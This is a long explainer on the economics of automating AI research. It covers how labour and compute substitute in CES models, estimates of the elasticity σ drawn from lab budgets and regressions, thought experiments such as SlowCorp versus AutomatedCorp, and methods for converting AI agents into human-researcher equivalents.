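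Greenblatt also objects that the formula limits research speed to a fixed multiple of the starting speed, however slow that is. For example, a company might have today's computers but only one employee, who thinks ten times more slowly than a normal researcher. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, the formula implies that unlimited labour would make this company less than six times as fast. Real laboratories with the same computers are surely far more than six times as fast as that one employee.

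A defender of the formula can answer that equal weights are wrong for that company, because one slow person could hardly use the experiments already available. In that case γ would be close to 0 and the ceiling very high. Today's laboratories compete hard for both chips and researchers, which suggests that neither weight is close to 0 for them. But this answer implies that the two inputs happen to be roughly in balance now, even though one grew many thousands of times as much as the other over the past decade.

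Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, which complicates the historical test. Companies would have bought more compute per researcher even if the two were poor substitutes, unless extra compute was useless without extra researchers. Whitfill and Wu use prices to estimate σ for AI companies, and find that compute and researchers are either substitutes or strong complements, depending on how they measure experiments.

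### Getting more from the same computers

Labour replaces compute by improving decisions about which experiments to run, at what size and for how long. Research taste is AI researchers' term for the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a model for forecasting AI capabilities, treats taste separately from coding. Faster coding gets experiments running sooner, which helps less as the project runs short of compute, while better taste raises the value of each experiment.

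The model combines coding labour and experiment compute in a CES function, with a central ρ of about −0.155, to get the amount of experimental work done. It then multiplies that amount by research taste to get research effort. Better taste can therefore raise research effort even when the amount of experimental work has reached a ceiling. In the model, human researchers at the 99.9th percentile have 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher.

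Suppose the model laboratory has enough compute for 100 equally large experiments a year, and ten of them lead to an improvement. If better choices double the success rate, it gets 20 improvements from the same compute. If it instead keeps its old success rate but recognises and stops failures a quarter of the way through, the 90 failures use as much compute as 22.5 full runs. The laboratory can then run about 308 experiments a year and get about 31 improvements.

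Doing both gives 50 improvements, five times the original number. Multiplying the separate gains of 2 and 3.1 would give 62, which is too high because a laboratory that chooses better has fewer failures to cut short. With a success rate of 10%, even perfect choices can raise the number of improvements at most tenfold. Any further gain would have to come from larger improvements.

Avoiding bugs saves runs that would otherwise produce nothing useful. Bugs can include misunderstandings, since a researcher who realises only after an experiment that its question was misguided has wasted as much compute as one who made a coding error. Running experiments at a smaller scale could save the most compute. A test that uses a tenth of the compute leaves enough for nine more, provided its result still holds for the full-sized model.

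An estimate can easily double-count the savings from better-chosen and shorter experiments. A measurement of how well real laboratories substitute labour for compute already includes whatever their researchers did to choose and shorten experiments. Multiplying it by a further allowance for research taste is justified only if AI would do this better than the people in the data, or in ways that the data couldn't capture.

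### Why small experiments may not be enough

Some methods work only in large models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, helped GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have helped GPT-2. Even with a million researchers, a lab that could only train models of GPT-2's size might have dropped the method.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this dependence on scale is widespread. Better algorithms have improved efficiency tens of thousands of times for frontier developers, but far less for those who train small models, whose gains from algorithms roughly match their gains from better hardware. An important innovation can therefore look modest in a small test, and a shortage of compute makes it harder to discover improvements as well as to use them.

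This suggests measuring E differently, as the number of near-frontier experiments. Suppose an experiment must use at least 1% as much compute as the largest training run to be informative. If the model laboratory's computers can do 100 units of work a year and its largest run takes 20, each experiment takes at least 0.2 units, so the laboratory can run at most 500 a year. If it doubles both its computing capacity and the size of its largest run, the maximum is still 500.

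Measured this way, the supply of experiments has not grown by eight orders of magnitude since 2012. It may even have shrunk, since training runs have grown faster than the computing available for tests. The historical objection to a negative ρ is then much weaker. If effective labour has grown about tenfold over the past decade while the number of near-frontier experiments stayed the same, then at ρ = −0.4, 1% more labour now adds 0.28% to research effort, compared with 0.5% at the start of the decade. Researchers would complain about a lack of compute but would still be worth hiring, which is roughly what laboratories report.

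Forethought draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. It argues that if near-frontier experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years as the number the world could run fell, but it didn't. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the research workforce grew over the same period and may have compensated for having fewer experiments.

Laboratories might also adapt. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that algorithms have favoured large scales partly because developers expected ever larger computers and had little reason to look for alternatives. A developer with a fixed supply of compute might search for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. It could also try to build the best possible model with much less training compute, so that many tests would be close to full size. A participant in the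 online discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* estimated that a developer who did this might give up three orders of magnitude of training compute, equivalent to a little over four years of algorithmic progress. That would be worthwhile if research at the smaller scale went a hundred times faster, but not if it went only twice as fast.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that more research could improve this. But they think it is unclear whether the compute needed for a useful experiment grows in proportion to the compute used in the largest training runs.

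### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that each employee was replaced by 30 AI copies that thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate, and the copies ran on additional computers. The interviewees estimated how long several years of normal progress would take, and how much various savings would speed up the experimental part of a project.

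| Researcher | Overall pace | Experiments without bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
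| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% faster | 10–15% faster | 15–20% faster |

Forethought summarises the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times the normal pace. With 900 times the labour and equal weights, the CES formula gives double the pace at ρ = −1 and 20 times the pace at about ρ = −0.07. The five answers therefore cover almost the whole range of ρ that economists and forecasters dispute. This conversion from pace to ρ is rough, because a faster company would have less computing than normal when it reached each milestone.

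Most of the five said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. They disagreed about how much waste could be removed by choosing experiments better. One thought competent researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as the noise in the results allows. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, and that AI researchers might pick more of them.

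They also said that coding takes up most of the cost of a small experiment, so abundant AI labour would make many more small experiments possible. Large runs would benefit less, partly because teams have usually removed the bugs at a smaller scale. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model, takes little compute, and one researcher thought a shortage of talent limited it more than a shortage of chips.

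The interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research work. Forethought found the participants through its interviewers' professional contacts and considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The estimates are informed guesses from people who had run such experiments, and the spread of the estimates is probably more informative than the average.

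### Three companies with the same compute

People may find it easier to judge what a laboratory would lose with less labour than what it would gain with more. Greenblatt and Lifland use this idea in a thought experiment about three companies. Each company has 10 million H100-years of compute in total (an H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip), but they differ in their staff and in how much time they have.

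| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that hired rapidly | World's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, so they get 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieved. They argue that the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so it should also bring a speed-up of at least ten times, and their best guess is 20 times.

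They allow for duplication by increasing staff fivefold in the lower step and 50-fold in the upper one. With exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, each increase is worth a little over threefold. They tell readers to ignore the practical difficulty of fitting a long training run into a week, and to assume that the AI researchers' thinking is as varied as people's.

The comparison depends on whether adding labour helps as much as removing it hurts, and under the CES formula the two effects can differ. SlowCorp has about 15 researcher-years of labour, NormalCorp 4,000 and AutomatedCorp 10 million. This calculation gives the two inputs equal weight at NormalCorp and leaves out duplication and the quality of staff. At ρ = 0, NormalCorp puts in 16 times as much research effort as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp 50 times as much as NormalCorp. At ρ = −0.4, these ratios are 59 and 5. Someone can therefore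 be certain that SlowCorp would do far worse than NormalCorp and still believe that the gains from extra labour have a low ceiling.

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss this possibility using the example of a wheat field. Taking away 99% of its water ruins the crop, but a hundred times the water hardly helps. They doubt that AI research is like this, because its inputs have varied widely without either becoming useless. They also imagine aliens who have our computers but think 50 times more slowly. SlowCorp's workforce would seem normal to the aliens, who could argue just as confidently that faster thinking would add little. Greenblatt and Lifland therefore see no grounds for expecting returns to fall off at the human level without a specific reason. Evidence about what laboratories would pay for more chips or more researchers could provide such a reason, since the aliens would have little use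 for more chips.

Several readers challenged the setup in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. One pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and that nobody has developed methods for working with that ratio. The reader thought a fairer SlowCorp would come from a world where researchers had always been that scarce, with far more automated searches and training runs that finish in a day. The reader expected this version to do much better than a SlowCorp created in today's world, but didn't know by how much. This weakens the inference, because an adapted SlowCorp would lose less than Greenblatt and Lifland assume, and the matching gain for AutomatedCorp would be smaller.

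Another reader thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one, because a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Someone replied that AutomatedCorp's staff are also 50 times as fast. Even with a pessimistic duplication exponent of 0.4, 50 times the workers gives about a fivefold speedup, on top of each worker's 50-fold speedup.

### When better algorithms add experiments

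A fixed ceiling assumes that the supply of experiments stays the same as AI improves. But if a new algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of given ability, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on such models. An alternative to the static CES calculation keeps the computers constant and adds this effect to the Jones law of motion:

dA/dt = δ · [(E · A^x)^γ · (L · A^y)^(1−γ)]^λ · A^(1−β)

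With exponents x and y, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the effective supply of experiments by x% and the output of the AI workforce by y%. If E and L stay constant, the pace of progress is proportional to A raised to the power λ · [γx + (1−γ)y] − β. Progress accelerates if this power is above 0 and slows if it is below. No one has yet measured y, which is probably the most important unknown in the model.

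This version combines the two inputs in Cobb-Douglas form, but a CES function can be used instead. If ρ is below 0, research effort then approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ) · E · A^x as labour grows without limit. This ceiling rises with efficiency if x is above 0.

The value of x can reverse the forecast. With ρ = −0.4, equal weights, λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 (so r = 1.5), unlimited labour at first raises the pace to 3.7 times its original level, whatever x is. If x is 0, because only near-frontier experiments are informative, the pace falls to 0.9 times the original level after efficiency has doubled four times. If x is 1, the pace has risen to 7.3 times the original level by then and is still climbing. The pace keeps rising after the initial jump only if x is greater than β/λ, which is 0.67 in this example.

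Epoch AI and Davidson could therefore agree on a ceiling of 5.7 today and still disagree about whether an acceleration would last. Davidson argues that efficient algorithms provide more experiments, which implies that x is close to 1. The dependence on scale that Gundlach and colleagues found suggests a lower value, and Chan and colleagues say more data is needed to settle the question. Laboratories could collect some of that data from their own records by estimating the smallest training run that would have revealed each improvement they adopted over several years.

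## How to split a research budget between staff and experiments

A laboratory pays for researchers and computers out of the same budget, so it chooses how to divide the money between them. If its managers choose sensibly, their choices are evidence about the weight on experiments, γ, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, whose values the calculations so far have assumed.

### Spending the last dollar

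Suppose the model laboratory pays its 1,000 researchers $700,000 a year each and rents its 100 units of compute for $10 million a year each. If another dollar of pay would add more research effort than another dollar of compute, the laboratory can do more research at the same cost by moving money from compute to pay. Each dollar it moves lowers the marginal product of labour and raises that of experiments. It should stop when the last dollar adds the same amount on either side. With w for the yearly cost of a researcher and p for the yearly price of a unit of compute, the condition is:

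marginal product of labour / w = marginal product of experiments / p

In the Cobb-Douglas formula, one more researcher adds (1−γ) · R/L to research effort, and one more unit of compute adds γ · R/E. Putting these into the condition and rearranging gives the ratio of the wage bill to the compute bill:

wL / pE = (1−γ) / γ

The right-hand side contains no prices, so the laboratory should spend a share γ of its budget on experiments and 1−γ on staff, whatever researchers and compute cost. If the price of compute halves, the laboratory should buy twice as much and spend the same amount on it.

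A budget therefore gives an estimate of the exponents. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, the same amounts as the model laboratory. The exponent on labour is then 0.7/1.7, or 0.41, and the exponent on experiments is 0.59. With these values, 1% more staff costs $7 million and raises research effort by 0.41%, while 1% more compute costs $10 million and raises it by 0.59%. An extra million dollars raises research effort by about 0.059%, whether spent on staff or compute. If the laboratory hired 10% more people and bought no more compute, research effort would rise by 4.0%, and the pace of progress by 3.0% at λ = 0.75.

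One budget is weak evidence of labour's exponent, though, because a laboratory loses little research effort by getting the split somewhat wrong. If the exponent were 0.6, a company that spent 41% of its budget on staff would still get 93% of the research effort that the best split would give. A company that is growing very fast might not notice the 7% loss.

### When prices change the shares

In a CES function, the ratio of the bills also depends on prices:

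wL / pE = ((1−γ)/γ)^σ · (w/p)^(1−σ)

At σ = 1 the price term disappears, leaving the Cobb-Douglas rule. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, the wage bill's share rises if σ is below 1, because the laboratory can't easily replace them with compute, and falls if σ is above 1, because the laboratory replaces enough labour to outweigh the higher relative wage. The table shows what the model laboratory should do if the price of compute halves and its budget stays at $1.7 billion.

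| σ | Researchers | Units of compute | Wage bill | Compute bill | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,417 | 142 | $992 million | $708 million | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1,208 | 171 | $846 million | $854 million | 50% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | $700 million | $1,000 million | 41% |
| 2 | 630 | 252 | $441 million | $1,259 million | 26% |

All four rows start from the same budget, so a modeller cannot calculate σ from a single year's accounts, but can calculate γ. If the modeller measures both inputs relative to their levels that year, γ equals compute's share of spending, here 0.59, whatever σ is. Using 0.59 instead of equal weights lowers the ceiling on research effort at ρ = −0.4 from 5.7 to 3.8.

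### Reported wage and compute bills

The OpenAI figures depend on which computing counts as research. Epoch AI, relying on press reports, lists 2024 spending of $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research, which OpenAI had spread over several years. A final training run mainly makes a product, so it doesn't belong in E. But as a reader pointed out in the online discussion of Whitfill and Wu's paper, $3 billion would pay for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, and much of it may have gone on experiments. If all $3 billion did, labour's exponent would fall from 0.41 to 0.15. TechSpot puts OpenAI's total research and development expenses at $7.81 billion in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, so the wage, research and training figures for 2024 leave at least $3 billion unexplained.

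The newest figures come from Anthropic, which published its accounts in the autumn of 2026 before a planned stock market listing. The company spent $1.711 billion on about 5,300 employees between July and September and $4.8 billion over the first nine months of the year, according to *Anthropic déclare des dépenses de personnel de 1,7 milliard de dollars*, which leaves $3.1 billion for the first half. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the first half's $8.95 billion compute bill went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that compute and infrastructure costs then rose to about $10 billion in the third quarter alone. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that went to research,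 so the last row of the table uses the first half's share, 66%.

| Company and period | Pay counted | Compute counted | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Salaries, $0.7bn | Research only, $1bn | 41% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Salaries, $0.7bn | Research and training, $4bn | 15% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | All staff with stock, $3.1bn | Training, research and internal use, $5.9bn | 34% |
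| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | All staff without stock, $0.9bn | Training, research and internal use, $5.9bn | 13% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | All staff with stock, $1.7bn | Assumed 66% of all compute, $6.6bn | 21% |

Anthropic's wage bill includes salespeople and lawyers, so using it overstates labour's share of research spending. The total research and development expense puts an upper limit on that share. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* recalculates the company's profit margin with half of this expense counted as a cost of sales, which implies that the full expense was about $9.7 billion in the first half of the year. Compute accounted for at least $5.93 billion of that, leaving at most $3.8 billion, or 39%, for research staff and everything else.

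Whether stock pay is counted affects labour's share more than which job titles are included. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that recorded stock pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half, so leaving it out reduces labour's share from 34% to 13%. The accounts still omitted a large class of share awards because they depend on the listing going ahead. The French report puts the cost of these awards at $8.2 billion on the day of the listing and a further $24.1 billion over the following two years or so. Spread evenly, the later sum is about $3 billion a quarter, more than the whole recorded wage bill. Adding it to the third quarter would raise labour's share from 21% to about 42%.

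The published bills are thus consistent with a γ from about 0.6 to nearly 0.9. If E counts only experiments, the low end has slightly better support, because the Anthropic figures and the wider OpenAI figure all include large final training runs. Anthropic's compute bill also includes Claude's own research work, which counts as labour.

### Estimating σ from past budgets

To estimate σ, an economist needs budgets from periods when relative prices differed. Taking logarithms of the equal-return condition gives:

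ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + σ · ln(γ/(1−γ))

On a chart with ln(w/p) along the bottom and ln(E/L) up the side, σ is the slope.

Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to four companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They gave each company its own constant, so lasting differences between companies don't affect the slope. They also assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025. Few of the quantities they needed were public.

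| Quantity | How they measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Includes staff outside research |
| Pay | Company accounts for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), otherwise job adverts, salary websites and news reports | Much of it is guesswork |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates for notable models, added up by company and year | A year without a major release repeats the previous year's figure |
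| Research compute | One third of training compute | The ratio comes from OpenAI in 2024 alone |
| Compute price | Rental price per calculation of the chips each company probably used | Companies also own chips |

With raw research compute as E, the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 and a second error of 0.66 from simulations. This would make labour and compute strong substitutes, with σ above 1 even at the bottom of the usual 95% range.

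They then counted near-frontier experiments instead. If T is training compute, their number is proportional to E/T, and the equation becomes:

ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1−σ) · ln(T) + constant

This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 and a simulated error of 0.42. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

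### Why the two versions disagree

Both versions start from companies spending a growing share of their research budgets on compute. They differ on whether compute was getting cheaper or more expensive at the time. The price of a calculation fell steeply relative to pay, but near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than calculations got cheaper.

Suppose the price of a calculation falls tenfold relative to pay and a laboratory increases its research compute per researcher 100-fold. Quantity has changed by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. Now suppose the largest training run has also grown 1,000-fold, and use the same accounts to count near-frontier experiments instead of calculations. The laboratory can run only a tenth as many of these experiments per researcher, and each costs 100 times as much relative to pay. Quantity has changed by the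 square root of the price change, so σ is 0.5.

In the paper, Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the raw-compute and frontier-experiment versions. In an earlier draft posted online, they leaned towards frontier experiments, arguing that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed σ. They conceded that this argument was far from conclusive. They also calculated research compute as a third of training compute, so any error in a training estimate enters both sides of the equation. Adding training compute would then probably change the slope even if the raw version were correct. Calculating one from the other also guarantees a close fit, so the frontier version's higher share of explained variation (98% against 86%) is not evidence for it.

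The fixed ratio is a bigger problem for the frontier version itself. If E is always a third of T, the number of near-frontier experiments never varies between companies or years. The estimate then depends entirely on how headcount changed with prices and training compute, with no observed change in the supply of experiments. The paper acknowledges that this could make the result badly wrong.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates on different samples and with different methods. The brackets in the table show the standard error, followed by the simulated error where they calculated one.

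| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34; 0.66) | −0.10 (0.18; 0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67; 0.63) | −0.77 (0.46; 0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45; 0.45) | −0.13 (0.13; 0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56; 0.81) | −0.01 (0.28; 0.42) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10; 0.12) | −0.13 (0.12; 0.16) |
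| Local wages as an outside source of variation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The paper describes these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the main estimate is above it. This matters less in practice than it might seem, because with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 caps research effort at more than 300 times the starting level. Still, changing one uncertain price series moved the raw estimate by much more than its stated error.

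One reason to change that price series, raised in the online discussion, is that better algorithms can let the same chips run more experiments, so the effective price of experiments falls faster than the rental price of chips. The researchers who made the raw estimate agreed that it would be wrong in that case. In the example above, a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency makes the effective price fall 100-fold and effective compute per researcher rise 1,000-fold, which reduces σ from 2 to 1.5. The frontier version doesn't change, because the same algorithms make experiments and full training runs cheaper by the same proportion.

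### Pay, hiring and the price of chips

The method relies on w and p being what one more researcher and one more unit of compute cost the laboratory. For pay, Whitfill and Wu mostly collected salaries and assumed that these make up 40% of total compensation. A constant percentage does no harm, since the equation's constant absorbs it, but a changing one biases the estimate of σ. Anthropic's recorded stock pay rose nearly eightfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* says headcount grew about 170% over the year to September. If pay in the example had also doubled through stock that the salary data missed, the relative price would have changed 20-fold instead of tenfold, and σ would be 1.5 instead of 2. Unmeasured growth in equity therefore makes researchers and compute look more substitutable than they are.

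Besides paying new researchers, a laboratory has to use established staff's time to interview and train them, and it may have to raise everyone's pay to attract more people. If the model laboratory has to raise all its researchers' pay by 1% to recruit ten more, those ten cost it $14 million a year instead of $7 million.

A reader of the online version suspected that such costs were large. He guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by about 1.5, and that doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. Labour's exponent would then be about 2.5 times that of compute, yet he thought the company's wage bill was only 0.28 times its research-compute bill. Under Cobb-Douglas the two ratios should be equal, but they differ by a factor of nine. The authors replied that the best available wage-to-compute ratio was OpenAI's 0.7, which reduces the gap to a factor of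 about 3.5. They agreed that hiring costs and bulk discounts on chips would bias σ, especially if these had changed over time, and suggested adding the previous year's headcount to the equation as a partial remedy. Hiring costs would explain the remaining gap if one more researcher on $700,000 cost the model laboratory about $2.5 million a year in all. That is possible in the current market, but the gap could just as easily come from errors in the reader's two multipliers, which were guesses.

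The price of compute is also hard to measure. Anthropic runs its chips as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, and says customers want more than it can supply. When it uses a chip for research, it therefore gives up the revenue that customers would have paid. In the first half of 2026, the company earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers. The next customer would probably bring in less than this average, but the true cost of research compute could easily be double the rental price. At double the price, labour's share of Anthropic's first-half spending would fall from 34% to 21%. If the shortage has worsened over the years, the true cost of compute has fallen less than rental prices suggest, and the raw estimate of σ is too low. Equity biases the estimate in the opposite direction, and there is no good reason to expect the two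 biases to cancel.

Anthropic bought much of the compute it now uses 12 to 18 months ago, so its current stock reflects the prices and demand forecasts of that time. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has since signed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. When it runs short, it rents extra capacity on short contracts, which cost significantly more than comparable multi-year ones. It spent $5.0 billion on these in the third quarter. The equal-return rule uses the price of the last unit of compute, which is probably this short-term price and therefore higher than the average rental rates used in a regression.

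### Four companies and one trend

Even with more accurate prices, the data would cover only four companies, two of them for three years or fewer. Standard errors clustered by company are unreliable with so few clusters. Over the period, compute got cheaper, companies got richer and training runs got bigger, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of prices from that of anything else that changed steadily. For instance, if researchers became better at using large computers, both their pay and their compute would have gone up without any substitution. To reduce this bias, Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers as a stand-in for what each company had to pay, reasoning that local wages don't otherwise affect how AI research works. This hardly changed the results, though local wages only weakly predict company pay in the frontier version.

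The compute figures are also far too low in absolute terms. A commenter calculated that the method values OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, when the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. The authors replied that a constant proportional error is absorbed by the equation's constant and doesn't affect σ, as long as the size of the error is unrelated to relative prices, but they agreed that the discrepancy should make people less confident in the estimates. It is hard to be sure the proportion was constant when the error is more than thirtyfold and the data cover a decade of rapid change.

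Even a perfect estimate for 2014 to 2024 might not apply to a laboratory full of AI researchers. In the discussion, the authors agreed that σ may not be constant, and described a case in which an acceleration starts while σ is above 1 and fades once σ falls below 1. Their raw estimate for 2020 onwards is lower, at 1.49, which would fit a declining σ, but the errors are too wide to tell. The historical data also come from a period when compute per researcher was rising, whereas abundant AI labour would make it fall. A CES function assumes that the same σ applies in both cases, an assumption that cannot be tested with past budgets. Like the factory data, the regression covers only the number of researchers, not their speed or ability.

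Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials, which would avoid many of these problems. A laboratory could randomly assign extra staff to some teams and extra compute to others, then compare how much each group improves the same model. It would not need to know any prices, and it could include teams with far less compute per person than usual, which is the situation AI labour would create.

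## How to convert AI agents into human researchers

The estimates so far count labour in researchers, but a laboratory that uses AI usually knows only how many AI instances (N) it runs. An instance counts as one researcher only if it can do all of a researcher's job, as fast and as well as a person, without taking up anyone's time. If the model laboratory ran 10,000 instances that met these conditions alongside its 1,000 people, it would have the labour of 11,000 researchers.

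The last condition fails even in ordinary programming. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates software teams of people and AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The agents write features and fix bugs, but developers have to supervise them, answer their design questions and help when they get stuck. In the simulation, agents are worthwhile only if they are good enough.

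We can't convert agents into human researchers by counting the computing they use, either. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten agents each had up to 1,000 GPU-hours for post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. One agent used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to those of two agents that had used about 1,000 each.

Converting AI agents into an equivalent number of human researchers has to start from what the agents get done. Researchers have tried this by looking at which tasks AI speeds up, which improvements it can find on its own, and how much the same improvements would cost if people made them.

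### When AI speeds up part of the work

Suppose a share f of a researcher's working time goes on tasks that AI makes s times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. A job that used to take one day now takes (1−f) + f/s days, so:

speed-up = 1 / ((1−f) + f/s)

If coding takes half of a one-day job and AI makes it eight times as fast, the job takes 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 days, a speed-up of 1.78. The model laboratory's 1,000 researchers then do the work of 1,780. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 2. The number of AI instances doesn't appear in the formula because, once coding is fast, more instances can't shorten the other half of the job.

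Both inputs are hard to measure. METR (2026) used a language model to judge how long 5,305 sessions with a coding agent would have taken without AI, and estimated that AI made this work about 1.5 to 13 times faster for seven members of its technical staff. With f = 0.5, that range of s gives total speed-ups of only 1.2 to 1.86. The share f matters more once s is large. At s = 8, raising f from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the total speed-up from 1.78 to 4.7.

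f is the share of working time that the tasks took before AI arrived, so Anthropic's figure of 80% of code written by AI does not mean that f is 0.8. If coding took half of a researcher's time and AI took over tasks that filled 80% of that half, f would be 0.4, and the speed-up could not exceed 1.67. The time people spend supervising agents also belongs in the denominator of the speed-up. If supervision takes 10% of the original working time, the speed-up in the earlier coding example falls from 1.78 to 1.51.

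People also use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An agent might take ten minutes to make a chart that would have taken a day by hand, but this doesn't save a day of work if nobody would have made the chart without the agent. Including such tasks makes s too high.

### Automation that approaches 100%

If AI does its share f of the tasks in almost no time, the formula simplifies to 1/(1−f). Thomas Kwa used this version for a forecast in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He guessed that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which implies a speed-up of 1.33 to 2.

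In the model, f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, getting ever closer to 1 without reaching it. If Z is effective compute as a multiple of the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, the model's equations reduce to:

speed-up = 1 + Z^v

The exponent v measures how much automation increases as AI becomes more capable. Kwa puts it between about 0.24 and 0.67. When AI can do half the tasks, the speed-up is 2. With v = 0.35, ten times the effective compute raises the share of tasks AI can do, f, to 69% and the speed-up to 3.2, and a hundred times raises them to 83% and 6. Raising f to 99%, where the speed-up is 100, takes about 500,000 times the effective compute. At the growth rate Kwa assumes for early 2026, about 13-fold a year, that would take around five years, which is in line with his median date of 2032.

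Most of the speed-up comes from automating the last few percent of tasks. Going from 98% to 99% automation raises it from 50x to 100x, whereas going from 0% to 50% raises it only from 1x to 2x. A small error in estimating how many of the last tasks are automated therefore greatly changes the forecast, and people presumably understand those tasks least.

In Kwa's model, a hundredfold speed-up in labour by itself makes progress only 1.6 to 5 times faster, because the model also includes compute and duplication. This range comes from an exponent on labour of between about 0.1 and 0.35. Kwa calls his parameters educated guesses, and he deliberately chose cautious assumptions. One is that no task can make up for another, so the slowest tasks always hold up the rest.

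### What eight times as much code implies

That assumption is hard to reconcile with data from Anthropic, which reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) worked out what this implies for researchers' uplift. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, code output could at most double however fast coding became, so an eightfold rise would be impossible.

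Code output and coding speed are different quantities. The speed-up of 1.78 applies when coding is eight times as fast per hour, and with fixed proportions it comes with only 1.78 times as much code. To explain eight times as much code, a model has to let researchers change how they divide their time. Kwa does this with a CES function:

uplift = [f · s^(σ−1) + (1−f)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for a researcher's other work, such as thinking, writing and analysing results. It differs from the elasticity between labour and experiments. At σ = 0 the formula becomes the partial-automation formula, and at σ = 1 it becomes s^f. The table assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time.

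| σ between coding and other work | Uplift if coding is 8 times as fast | Uplift if code output is 8 times as high | Coding speed implied by that output | Time now spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 2.75 | 23 times | 17% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 8 times | 50% |
| 2 | 4.50 | 2.91 | 4.8 times | 83% |

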